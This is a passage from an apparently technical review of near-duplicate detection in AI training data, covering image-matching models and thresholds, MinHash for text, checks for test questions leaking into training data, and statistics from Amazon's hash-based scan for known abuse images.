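These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same images they used to score the models. SSCD's 0.93 and 0.82 also don't apply to the run on the full collection, where the researchers resized the images to a fixed size. Resizing all the test images to one fixed size made processing about ten times as fast but lowered precision to 0.84. The full run also used a stricter threshold of 0.86, which may have recovered some of that precision.

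A much larger test produced a similar ranking. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) studied how well a fingerprint can match a copy to the record of its origin. They altered 2,000 product photographs in 35 ways and searched for each altered copy in a registry of 98,985 images. They set each model's threshold so that about one in 10 million comparisons with an unrelated image would produce a false match.

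| Model | Type | Right original ranked first | Right original ranked first and above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | Copy detection | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| DINOv2-B | General, trained on images alone | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| PDQ | Perceptual hash | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| pHash, 256 bits | Perceptual hash | 58.9% | 49.2% |
| OpenCLIP | General, trained on images and captions | 86.4% | 35.6% |

OpenCLIP's two figures show that a model can be good at search but poor at detecting duplicates. It ranked the right original first far more often than PDQ did, but PDQ detected more copies once the threshold was applied. OpenCLIP gives high scores to unrelated pictures of similar things, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes many true copies.

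The hashes did worse than SSCD mainly on geometric changes. All the models coped well with compression and resizing, but the hashes missed far more cropped and rotated copies than SSCD did. *MONET* explains that a flip or a crop moves the broad pattern that pHash records. The copy's code can then be as far from the original's as an unrelated picture's code is, so no threshold can separate the copy from the unrelated picture.

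SSCD's lead depends on the test. Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested the models on DISC21, a standard public collection for copy detection. They measured average precision, which is higher when a model ranks true matches above false ones. SSCD scored 0.795 on DISC21 and DINOv2-B scored 0.460, but on the product photographs the scores were much closer, at 0.763 and 0.703. SSCD's developers trained it on DISC21, using alterations from the same software library that produced the collection's altered copies, so the DISC21 results overstate SSCD's advantage on other images. Because DISC21 is licensed for non-commercial use, Kazempourradi and colleagues left SSCD out of their recommendations and named DINOv2-B as the best model with a permissive licence.

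The product test may be slightly biased against OpenCLIP. Before scoring the models, the researchers used PDQ, SSCD and DINOv2-B to find and remove existing duplicates from the collection. This would have removed many of the pairs that those three models were most likely to match wrongly. They didn't use OpenCLIP for this step, so the pairs it was likely to match wrongly stayed in.

The results of Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, look quite different. They were building SEA-VL, a collection of images from Southeast Asian cultures. For each method, they had people judge whether the 50 pairs it rated most similar were duplicates. SigLIP was right for 59.33% of its pairs, an embedding model called Nomic for 48.67%, CLIP for 32.67% and pHash for 2.00%.

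These are low figures for each method's most confident matches. They may be low partly because the sample contained few true copies, since some of the pictures were contributors' own photographs. Each method had to return 50 pairs, even if fewer true pairs existed. The test also did not measure recall. It suggests which of these models to prefer on such pictures, but it is weak evidence of how accurate a whole pipeline would be. The comparison did not include SSCD. The SEA-VL team chose Nomic over the more precise SigLIP because Nomic processed more than five times as many images per second.

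### Copies, variants and templates

Some tests disagree because they define a duplicate differently. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that models rarely confused two separate photographs of the same product, with the highest rate being 0.7%, for SSCD. But SSCD matched 139 of 216 recoloured or remounted copies of a picture to the original, while DINOv2-S (a smaller version of DINOv2) matched 96 and PDQ matched 31. A developer removing repeated photographs would call most of these matches correct, but a shop that sells the same phone case in five colours would call them errors.

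How the catalogue treated near-copies of this kind affected detection more than the choice of model did. When the researchers left them in and labelled them as different items, they had to set the thresholds so strictly that detection fell to between 17% and 24% for nearly all the methods tested. At the same permitted error rate, SSCD had detected 72.5% on the cleaned data.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) deliberately uses a broad definition of duplicates, which includes two copies of the same form that people have filled in differently. RVL-CDIP is a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from American tobacco litigation, used to train models to classify documents as invoices, letters, forms and other types. Larson and Leach reasoned that a document's type depends mostly on its layout, so one completed form gives a model enough information to classify the other. In a training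 set for an image generator, the same rule would remove pictures that share a layout but contain different words, a mistake *MONET* illustrates with its quotation images.

Other developers want to remove redundant images in general, including ones that nobody would call copies. Hu and colleagues describe SemDeDup, an earlier method that defines redundancy as closeness in embedding space, and cite it as evidence that removing redundant items can make training more efficient. *MONET* describes two early web collections, LAION-5B and COYO-700M, which are among the largest open sets, as largely uncurated and highly redundant. For reducing general redundancy, a model that places photographs of two different golden retrievers close together in embedding space may be doing what the developer wants.

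A second check can filter out false matches from a broad similarity search. In the Hunyuan pipeline, the developers can compare the text inside two images, or the questions and answers attached to them, before treating the pair as duplicates. This would keep both tables when two have the same layout but different contents. The check adds little computation because it runs only on pairs already matched by their embeddings.

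### Why thresholds do not carry over

*MONET* and the Harvard project used the same released version of SSCD, but *MONET* treated pairs scoring above 0.75 as duplicates, while Mendez and colleagues required at least 0.86. Both thresholds can be reasonable. Engravings, ornaments and page furniture from old books resemble each other more than web photographs do, so they may well need a higher threshold.

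SSCD's developers recommended the 0.75 threshold because it gave 90% precision on DISC21. That precision might not hold on another collection, so *MONET* examined samples of pairs from successive 0.05-wide bands of similarity. It judged the pairs above 0.75 to be consistently near-duplicates and those below it to be related but distinct, such as different frames from one series. The check was worthwhile but didn't rule out false matches above the threshold, since the template graphics with different data scored at least 0.91.

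The size of the collection matters even more than its contents. *MONET*'s collection held about 116.7 million images when the SSCD stage began. If SSCD's false-match rate at *MONET*'s threshold had been one in 10 million comparisons, the strict rate in the test by Kazempourradi and colleagues, each image would have had about 12 false matches, and the software would have removed most of the collection. It removed 5.22 million images, under 5%, so the false-match rate must have been far lower. Developers therefore cannot use a benchmark that stops at one in 10 million to choose a threshold for 100 million images.

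Choosing a threshold from a small test is even riskier, because chance matches increase with the number of pairs compared. In the Harvard test, the best threshold for a 64-bit pHash was 14 differing bits. If the bits were independent coin tosses, two unrelated images would come that close about once in 280,000 comparisons. The test's 376 images make 70,500 pairs, so a chance match would probably not occur. Among the 43.7 million images of the full collection, the same threshold would produce more than 3 billion chance matches. The full run avoided this by using a longer hash and a much stricter threshold.

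A single company may also need several thresholds. Hu and colleagues report using one embedding model for four types of Hunyuan data. They calibrated the threshold separately for each type, setting it at 0.85 for web pages, 0.90 for science and engineering pages, and 0.93 for both tables and scenes containing text. Even at the strict 0.93 setting, about 70% of the tables had at least one match, compared with 9% of the scenes.

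### Duplicates that no model proposed

People cannot label every pair in a large collection, so researchers usually use a model to select candidate pairs and label only those. Recall measured this way covers only the duplicates among those candidates.

In their audit of RVL-CDIP, Larson and Leach used CLIP to find the ten training pages most similar to each of the 40,000 test pages. They then applied two stricter checks, one matching small details between the page images and the other comparing the recognised text. To set the thresholds, they judged 1,472 candidate pairs by hand, of which 403 were true duplicates. The pipeline found 82.9% of these and made no false matches. On the full benchmark, it found that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate in the training set, which is probably an undercount given the duplicates it missed in the hand-judged sample.

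The paper calls this rate a lower bound because the pipeline was tuned to avoid false matches, even though that meant missing about one pair in six. This reasoning holds if precision is close to 100%. With no errors among roughly 334 declared matches, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate would be about 0.9%, and perhaps somewhat higher because the thresholds were tuned on the same pairs. An error rate that low is far too small to overturn the finding.

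Dividing 35.2% by 0.829 to get a corrected rate of 42% would be a mistake. That rate could be too high, because a test page may have several duplicates in the training set and counts if the pipeline finds any of them, so missing a sixth of the pairs need not mean missing a sixth of the pages. It could also be too low, because all the hand-judged pairs came from CLIP's top ten suggestions. The 82.9% recall therefore excludes duplicates that CLIP ranked eleventh or lower, and true recall could be well below it.

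Gröger and colleagues went further and measured part of what their candidate search had missed. Their benchmark uses about 16,600 photographs of skin conditions. To find near-duplicates, they paired each image with its nearest neighbour according to DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and asked medically knowledgeable volunteers to judge the pairs. They repeated the search among the confirmed duplicates until no more turned up. This method saved a lot of work, but it relied on DINO always placing an image closer to its duplicates than to anything else.

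To check, they ranked all possible pairs by three other methods: pHash, a pixel-based measure called SSIM, and a second neural network, trained on labelled photographs. They drew 150 pairs at random from each method's 5,000 most similar pairs that DINO had not proposed, and showed them to three experts.

| Source of the pairs | Pairs checked | Duplicates confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| pHash | 150 | 0 |
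| SSIM | 150 | 0 |
| Second neural network | 150 | 26 |

Nine of the 26 pairs joined images that the benchmark had already grouped together through other pairs. The other 17 were new. If the sample is representative, the second network's 5,000 pairs contain between 360 and 870 duplicates that the benchmark had not recorded. Missing them would not have lowered a tool's score on the benchmark.

The omission did not change which method performed best. SelfClean, a cleaning tool that uses self-supervised embeddings, had an AUROC of 91.7% on the original pairs and 91.8% with all 450 audited pairs added. AUROC is the chance that a method scores a random duplicate pair above a random non-duplicate pair, so 50% is guessing. pHash and SSIM stayed near 50%. SelfClean also placed 13 of the 17 new duplicates among its 5,000 highest-ranked pairs, compared with three for pHash and six for SSIM.

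The benchmark is therefore reliable for comparing these methods but less reliable for estimating how many duplicates a method misses. The audit has the same limitation, because the experts could only review pairs that at least one of the four methods ranked highly.

### What the share removed can tell you

Developers often report how much of a collection they removed as duplicates. The figure is easy to produce, but it says nothing about accuracy.

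| Pipeline | What the figure covers | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| *MONET* | Safety filtering and later duplicate removal | 8.0% |
| *HiDream-O1-Image* | SSCD embeddings | about 20% |
| Cahyawijaya and colleagues | Nomic embeddings | about 26% |
| Mendez and colleagues | Perceptual hash alone | 22.2% |
| Mendez and colleagues | SSCD embeddings alone | 31.0% |

*MONET*'s 8.0% looks much lower than the others mainly because of how it was counted. *MONET* calculated it from a merged collection of 121.1 million images, after removing about 19.7 million duplicates from within the individual sources. The 8.0% also includes images that failed a safety filter. Counting only the duplicates removed after that filter gives 6.0%. Adding the earlier duplicates to both that count and the starting total gives about 19%.

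The Harvard figures show the opposite difficulty, since the hash and the embeddings gave different results on the same 43.7 million images. The embeddings may have found copies that the hash missed, or matched images that merely looked alike, and it's impossible to tell which from the percentages alone. Mendez and colleagues cautiously removed an image only when both methods agreed. This removed 19.6% of the 28.1 million images left after other filtering, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the first two.

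The removal rate is not a substitute for precision and recall. Suppose a collection of 1,000 images contains 200 surplus copies. One tool removes exactly those 200, while another removes 100 of them and 100 unique images. Both reduce the collection by 20%, but the second tool's precision and recall are each 50%, compared with 100% for the first.

### Signs of a loose or strict threshold

If the threshold is too loose, the developer loses different pictures that share a layout, a subject or a setting, and keeps only one from each group. The damage tends to show first in the largest groups. Reducing 418,436 barcodes to one would do little harm to most models, but reducing 824,599 ornaments to one would erase much of the value of a collection of historical books. Inspecting the largest groups by eye takes little time and can reveal this failure before the developer deletes any images.

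A threshold that is too strict leaves duplicates in the dataset. The model then trains on those images more often than on others and may memorise them, so it can later reproduce them closely. *MONET* describes memorisation as a particularly pressing concern for diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, and *HiDream-O1-Image* also gives it as a reason for deduplicating.

A large average reduction in duplicates can hide images that still repeat many times. If a picture has 1,000 copies in various crops and colours, a strict threshold might split them into 50 groups. The software then keeps one copy from each group and deletes the other 950, but the model is still trained on the picture 50 times in each pass through the data. The number of remaining copies of the most repeated images is therefore more informative than the total number deleted. A developer concerned about memorisation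 can also check whether the finished model's outputs closely match images in the training set.

Checking pairs just above and just below the threshold, as the *MONET* team did, helps catch both kinds of error near the boundary, but it won't find copies that score far too low. To estimate how many copies the search misses, a developer can add altered copies of some images from the collection and count how many the software finds, much as Kazempourradi and colleagues did. The result will depend on the alterations. In their test, every method struggled most when the original filled only part of a larger picture, because one embedding has to describe the whole scene. Larson and Leach's detail matching is better suited to such cases, but their pipeline applied it only to pairs that CLIP had already selected.

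## Finding near-duplicate text

Mirror sites, aggregators and pages built from templates fill web text with repeats. The standard tool for finding them is MinHash. *LSHBloom* (2024), which introduces a version that needs less memory, lists GPT-3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the language models whose developers used MinHash. One advantage of MinHash over the image tools is that a short formula gives the chance that it will catch two documents with a given overlap.

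### Overlap between documents

MinHash treats a document as a set of short word sequences. The software slides a window along the text and records, for example, every run of five consecutive words (a 5-gram). The similarity of two documents *A* and *B* is then their Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

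The sentences "The committee approved the new budget on Monday" and "The committee approved the new budget on Tuesday" each contain four 5-grams. Together they have five distinct 5-grams and share three of them, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. If they differed in the word "new" instead of the last word, they would share no 5-grams and their similarity would be 0.

Longer documents are less fragile, but small differences still add up quickly. Suppose scanning software misreads one word in every 35 on a printed page, evenly spaced. Each error replaces five sequences with five new ones, so for every 35 words, the scan and a clean copy share 30 of 40 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.75. With one error in every 15 words, they share 10 of 20, a similarity of 0.5, even though a person would immediately recognise either scan as the same page.

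### MinHash and its detection curve

MinHash avoids comparing full sets by replacing each one with a short signature. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the settings used for FineWeb, a web collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

1. A hash function turns every 5-gram in a document into a random-looking number, and the software keeps only the smallest. Each sequence in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two documents agree only if that sequence is one they share. The chance that they agree is therefore exactly their Jaccard similarity, *s*.
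2. The software repeats this with 112 different hash functions, which gives each document a signature of 112 numbers.
3. It cuts the signature into 14 bands of 8 numbers and sorts documents by the contents of each band.
4. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band. The software joins the pairs into groups and keeps one document from each group at random.

The formula follows from these steps. All *r* numbers in a band agree with probability *s*ʳ, so a band fails to match with probability 1 − *s*ʳ. All *b* bands fail with probability (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ, and the chance of catching the pair is

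1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ.

FineWeb's MinHash deduplication uses 14 groups of 8 hashes and flags two documents as near-duplicates if all 8 hashes match in at least one group. For a pair with similarity 0.75, the chance of a match in any given group is 0.75⁸, or about 0.100. The chance that no group matches is therefore about 0.900¹⁴, or 0.23, so MinHash catches about 77% of such pairs.

Other projects use different numbers and sizes of bands. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish writing from before 1918, uses 8 bands of 8. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), a collection of mathematical web pages, uses 20 bands of 13, and RefinedWeb, an earlier web collection, used 450 bands of 20. The formula gives very different results for the four settings.

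| Similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 8 bands of 8 | 20 bands of 13 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 38% | 18% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 57% | 38% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 77% | 68% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 99% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

The threshold a developer quotes for MinHash is roughly the similarity at which the chance of detecting a pair rises most steeply, and MinHash can still miss many pairs above it. *Nemotron-CC-Math* gives its target as 0.8, but its bands catch only about two thirds of pairs at that similarity. Using more hash functions makes the rise steeper, but Penedo and colleagues decided that the sharper cut-off from RefinedWeb's 9,000 functions did not justify the extra computation.

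A way to sharpen the cut-off with less computation is to use loose bands and then check the candidate pairs. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a Somali web corpus, uses 16 bands of 4, which by the formula catch more than 99.9% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8. It then calculates each candidate pair's exact similarity and rules out those below 0.8. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which builds multilingual training sets, uses the same 14 bands of 8 as FineWeb but also requires an estimated similarity above 0.8, a check that a pair with a true similarity of 0.75 would pass only about one time in nine. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* also compares runs of five characters, while FineWeb compares runs of five words, so a similarity of 0.8 means something different in the two collections.

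False matches are a smaller problem for text than for image hashes, because unrelated documents share few runs of five words. At a similarity of 0.1, FineWeb's bands would wrongly match about one pair in 7 million, and at 0.01, fewer than one in 700 trillion. Mistakes are more likely with pages that share a long template and differ only in a small amount of content.

### What "deduplicated" can mean

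A developer who describes a corpus as deduplicated may not have looked for altered copies. *LSHBloom* reports that CCNet, a pipeline Meta used for its Llama models, splits text at line breaks and compares hashes of the pieces, which finds only identical ones. The standard method for Dolma, the training data for the first Olmo models, likewise removes paragraphs that match exactly.

The developer may also have searched for duplicates only within parts of the corpus, not across the whole. FineWeb comes from 96 snapshots of the web that the non-profit Common Crawl took over a decade, and Penedo and colleagues searched each snapshot separately. A page that appears in 50 snapshots can therefore remain in the dataset 50 times. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) took two widely used collections that had already been through some form of deduplication and estimated how much would remain after a search across the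 whole of each. A version of FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, would shrink from 5.4 trillion tokens to 1.1 trillion, and a collection called DCLM from 3.8 trillion to 1.0 trillion.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind DCLM, shows that duplicates remained largely because the data was cleaned in separate parts. MinHash removed 45% of the documents from the team's reconstruction of RefinedWeb, which they had cleaned in 16 parts, but removed nothing more from the official RefinedWeb release.

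Some copies share too few exact words to be detected at any of these settings. In the Polish corpus, MinHash removed just 418 of 298,102 documents, or 0.225% of the text. *Wieszcz-XIX* treats this as a lower bound, partly because a clean transcription and a scan of the same work in old spelling share little wording. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) tested detection of such copies on 27,210 historical news articles with 122,876 known duplicate pairs. Neural networks trained to recognise the same article despite scanning errors clearly outperformed both hashing and counts of shared word sequences.

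To interpret a developer's claim that it deduplicated its training text, a reader needs to know the sequence length, the band settings, any second check on candidate matches, and which parts of the corpus the developer compared.

### Repeats and memorisation

The best-known reason to remove repeated text is that models memorise it. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a standard web dataset. When models trained on such data wrote without a prompt, they copied over 1% of their output word for word from the training text. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

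*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that the same models memorised less. But it suggested that passages repeated very often in the original data remained a problem, because no method that scales to hundreds of gigabytes finds every copy. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that in heavily repetitive datasets, the number of exact and near copies of a passage accounted for most of the memorisation.

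Altered copies of a passage also contribute to its memorisation. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) added artificial 100-token passages, and altered versions of each, to the training data of four small language models. They measured how easily a model's output probabilities revealed that it had trained on the original passage, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones.

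A version with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 times the effect of an exact copy, so two such versions had more effect than one exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, a version had 0.13 to 0.19 times the effect. MinHash would almost never find even the version with 10 tokens replaced. If those tokens are chosen at random, about 59% of the five-token sequences survive, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.42. With FineWeb's bands, MinHash would catch such a pair about 1% of the time if the passage is the whole document, and less often if it sits inside two otherwise different pages.

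Shilov and colleagues found slightly altered copies of passages in SlimPajama, a dataset whose makers had removed nearly half the original data by comparing whole documents. They picked 100 passages that each still appeared word for word about 1,000 times. From a search of 5% of the data, they estimated that each passage also had roughly 4,000 altered versions within 14 token edits. The usual stricter method, deleting every exact repeat of 50 tokens, would still leave about 2,500 altered versions of each passage within 20 edits. They chose these passages because they were repeated unusually often, but the dataset contains more than 700,000 sequences repeated at least as often.

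Rewording is much less of a concern for memorisation. A paraphrase contributed 0.13 to 0.34 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, depending on which model wrote it, and paraphrases that kept more of the original wording contributed more. Someone who wants to stop a model from reciting private or copyrighted text would therefore gain more from a better search for partly matching wording than from a search for matching meaning. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

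### When removing more makes a model worse

Penedo and colleagues expected that searching for duplicates across all 96 snapshots would give a better model than searching each one separately. They started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, deleting text that matched what they had already kept. This cut the collection to 4 trillion tokens and removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots. A model trained on a sample of the result did little better than one trained on data with no deduplication. Searching each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave a clearly better model.

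To find out why, they trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived from a 2013 snapshot and another on text that the search had deleted from it. The model trained on the deleted text was better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. Good pages probably stay online for years and turn up in many crawls, so deleting whatever appeared in a later snapshot left mostly poor pages in the older ones.

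The experiment is weaker evidence that repeats are harmless, because the test models trained on only 350 billion of the 20 trillion tokens, and a sample that small would leave out most copies of a page. Penedo and colleagues simulated a collection made of 100 identical snapshots and found that almost every document in a sample of a billion tokens would be unique, while most documents in a sample of a trillion would appear several times. A developer who trains on the full collection would encounter repeats that were mostly absent from the experiment.

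Smaller collections can give the opposite result. *Primus* (2025) extracted 1.21 billion tokens about cybersecurity from FineWeb, and deduplication reduced them to 0.23 billion. A model trained on those did significantly better on cybersecurity questions than one trained on a random 0.23 billion tokens from the same extract. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other languages, found that deduplication usually helped, but how much varied widely between languages. Its developers then repeated some of the remaining documents, guided by how many copies of each there had been originally. This helped even in languages where deduplication alone had done little.

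Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured how much repeated documents harm a model when the quality of the text stays the same. Repeated documents always made up 10% of the training data, but they ranged from a few documents repeated many times to many documents repeated a few times. The damage was greatest between these extremes. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, it peaked at around 100 to 150 repeats, where the model did only as well as one trained without repeats using 67% of the computation. That figure depends on a curve fitted to six models, all tiny by current standards, but the damage peaked between the extremes at every model size. The most harmful number of repeats fell as the models grew, from about 1,400 for the smallest.

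These results are consistent with FineWeb's. Training on repeated text wastes computation, but removing the repeats helps only if the remaining text is as good as what was removed. A developer who chooses which copy to keep and checks the quality of the remaining text can avoid much of the trouble Penedo and colleagues had.

Larger models may also waste computation on documents that share a meaning but few words. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared how a model's parameters would change after training on a text and after training on its translation. In weak models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from unrelated English texts, but they grew more similar as models became more capable, so the translation acted more like a repeat. This is consistent with the finding that models memorise wording, because a model can learn little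 new from a translation without becoming better at reciting the original. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to measure the effect of such duplicates directly, so they used exact repeats as a worst-case substitute.

### Searching for test questions

Jaccard similarity is a poor way to find test questions in training data. A 10,000-word page may contain an entire 40-word question, but their similarity will be close to zero. Developers instead measure what share of the question's word sequences appear in the page.

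Published checks differ in how much overlap with a test item they allow. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the company Reflection, describes removing any document that contains at least 30% of a test item's 13-token sequences. A 40-token question has 28 of these, so a document would have to share at least nine, for example by repeating 21 tokens in a row. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, looks for a matching sequence of 8 tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses strings of 50 characters and calls a test item clean if fewer than 20% of them appear in the corpus and dirty if at least 80% do. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that published checks with different sequence lengths and text clean-up aren't directly comparable.

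The highest rate in *K2-Horizon* was 0.026% of documents, in one set of reasoning examples. This counts only copied wording, and the developers state that their check will not find a paraphrased or translated question. A paraphrase can keep the problem and its answer without sharing any long run of words with the original, and a translation shares almost no words with it.

Translation is becoming a problem because developers now translate training data in bulk. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) is a trillion-token corpus of translated text in 36 languages, released without removing test items. If an English source page contains a test question, translations of the question may appear in dozens of languages, and a search for the English wording will miss them. Checking the English pages before translating them avoids this, and the corpus's developers did so for their own experiments.

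Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much standard checks miss. They searched the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items with the same content as questions from two programming benchmarks, CodeForces (competition problems) and MBPP (short Python exercises). They then ran the standard checks on the confirmed pairs.

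| Check | Share of CodeForces pairs removed | Share of MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13-gram overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| MinHash with 13-gram overlap | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| All checks combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

They found at least one such match for 76% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP exercise. But they defined a match broadly, as any training item that would teach a model to solve the test question, including a more general problem or code that someone wrote independently. One of their MBPP examples is an ordinary function for flattening a nested list, which many programmers would call basic knowledge rather than a leaked test question. The 100% figure for MBPP therefore reflects how simple the exercises are as much as what the training data contains.

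Such matches can still raise scores. The researchers trained three models on 10,000 examples, including 500 rewritten versions of questions from half of a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. These models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse during training. The researchers call the amount of rewritten text realistic because each question had four rewritten versions per 10,000 examples, the rate they estimated for MBPP. But they included rewritten versions of 125 questions at once, so 5% of the training data came from one benchmark, which is a large share. In a separate experiment, training on rewritten puzzles from another benchmark, ZebraLogic, barely raised scores and sometimes lowered them.

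### Embedding checks and their false matches

Embeddings can find matches that word matching misses, but they also return many texts that are merely on the same topic. Spiesberger and colleagues examined the training items closest to each test question. Almost none of the pairs at the low end of the similarity range were true matches, while between 60% and 85% of those above a cosine similarity of 0.8 were. Deleting everything above 0.8 would therefore remove between one and four harmless items for about every six true matches, and would still miss true matches that scored lower.

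Checking only the closest training item would miss most of the contaminated CodeForces problems. The closest item was a true match for only 28% of CodeForces problems, while 76% had a true match among the closest 100 items from each dataset.

A very low removal rate from an embedding check is hard to interpret. *Nemotron-CC-Math* removed every document with a similarity above 0.9 to a test question or answer, less than 0.002% of the collection. Most of its sources had already been through earlier checks, so there may have been little left to find. The threshold may also have been too high, particularly for catching a short question in a long page, whose embedding would mostly reflect the other text.

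Some developers now use a language model to judge the pairs that an embedding search finds. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes combining exact matching, 8-gram overlap, embeddings and a language-model check. For programming problems, Reflection's reviewers use a language model to help assess whether a solution in the training data would solve the test problem after only mechanical changes.

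Spiesberger and colleagues tested their judge on 190 pairs of problems they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-matching pairs. It did worse on pairs that only partly overlapped, missing 30% of them for CodeForces and 17% for MBPP.

As with image matching, precision depends on how common true matches are. About 40% of the closest MBPP candidates were true matches, and at that rate at least nine in ten of the judge's acceptances should be correct. If only one in 100 candidates were a true match, false acceptances would outnumber correct ones by more than five to one.

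## Scanning a training set for known abuse images

Known abuse images are so rare in web data that a scan for them can easily raise more false alarms than correct ones. In the most extreme published example, Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web in 2025 before training its foundation models on them. Amazon (2026) reported in a letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the scan flagged 1,098,047 items as possible CSAM. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them and rejected the rest.

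Investigators have also published counts for two open datasets, LAION-5B and NudeNet. Each count depends on the hash list, the kind of hash and who checked the matches.

### Amazon's loose threshold

The precision of Amazon's scan was

4,376 / 1,098,047 = 0.0040, or 0.40%.

About one in 251 flags was correct. By comparison, reviewers at Google confirmed about 99% of the items that hash matching flagged in 2023 and 2024.

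Amazon's tool compared each item's hash with a database of known abuse material, and the company expected many false matches. A spokesperson told Bloomberg in January 2026 that Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything (Bloomberg's investigation also ran in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*).

A loose threshold is a reasonable choice for cleaning a training set. In its public report on the year, Amazon says it scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least 2 billion, the false matches made up at most 0.055% of the data, and removing them would hardly affect a model.

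Nobody outside Amazon can tell how many extra copies the loose threshold caught. Humans reviewed the flagged items, so if Amazon also kept the distance for each match, it could count how many of the 4,376 confirmed items a stricter threshold would have missed and how many false matches it would have avoided. This would be a rare test on real CSAM, the kind Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel sought without success.

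The low precision does not prove that the hash function was bad, because a developer could get a million false matches without choosing a loose threshold. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the list it shares with companies held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025. By the formula for expected false matches, scanning 5 billion items against a list of that size would produce about 1.2 million false matches even at PhotoDNA's advertised rate of one in 50 billion comparisons. The 5 billion is a guess and Amazon may have used another list, so the similarity between this total and Amazon's is not evidence about Amazon's tool.

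Amazon has not disclosed the hash function, the threshold, the list or the exact number of items scanned. It told Bloomberg that it did not use Thorn's technology for the scan. It also has not explained what its reviewers counted as a false positive. Most false positives were presumably different pictures that fell within the threshold. Some could have been correct matches to listed images that the reviewers did not consider illegal.

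### How the reports misled people

Deleting a million harmless items did little damage, but Amazon also sent NCMEC all 1,098,047 flags before anyone had reviewed them. US law requires online services to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline when they become aware of it, but does not specify what a report must contain.

Amazon already had a more careful process for Amazon Photos, where Thorn's Safer tool finds hash matches and human reviewers verify them. The service reported 21,437 images in 2025.

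NCMEC told the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn that the reports from the training data scan contained neither the file nor its hash value, according to her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. NCMEC therefore could not check whether a match was right. The reports also gave no source, so NCMEC could not ask a website to take an image down or pass a lead to the police. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* states that none of the 1.1 million reports were actionable.

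The "Generative AI" checkbox on NCMEC's reporting form made matters worse because companies ticked it for images made by AI, users' attempts to make them, and photographs of real abuse found in training data. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The headline was about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet, but none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material.

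The press release for a Senate bill meant to keep CSAM out of AI models repeated the mistake, citing the *Times* article as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated. The misunderstanding lasted six months, until Bloomberg published its investigation. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that Pfefferkorn and colleagues had warned about the ambiguous checkbox before the *Times* article appeared.

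Pfefferkorn's letter of correction initially described all 380,000 reports as matches to known CSAM, and a later update added that many were probably false. If Amazon's precision was the same throughout the year, only about 1,500 of the reports were correct. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only the week before.

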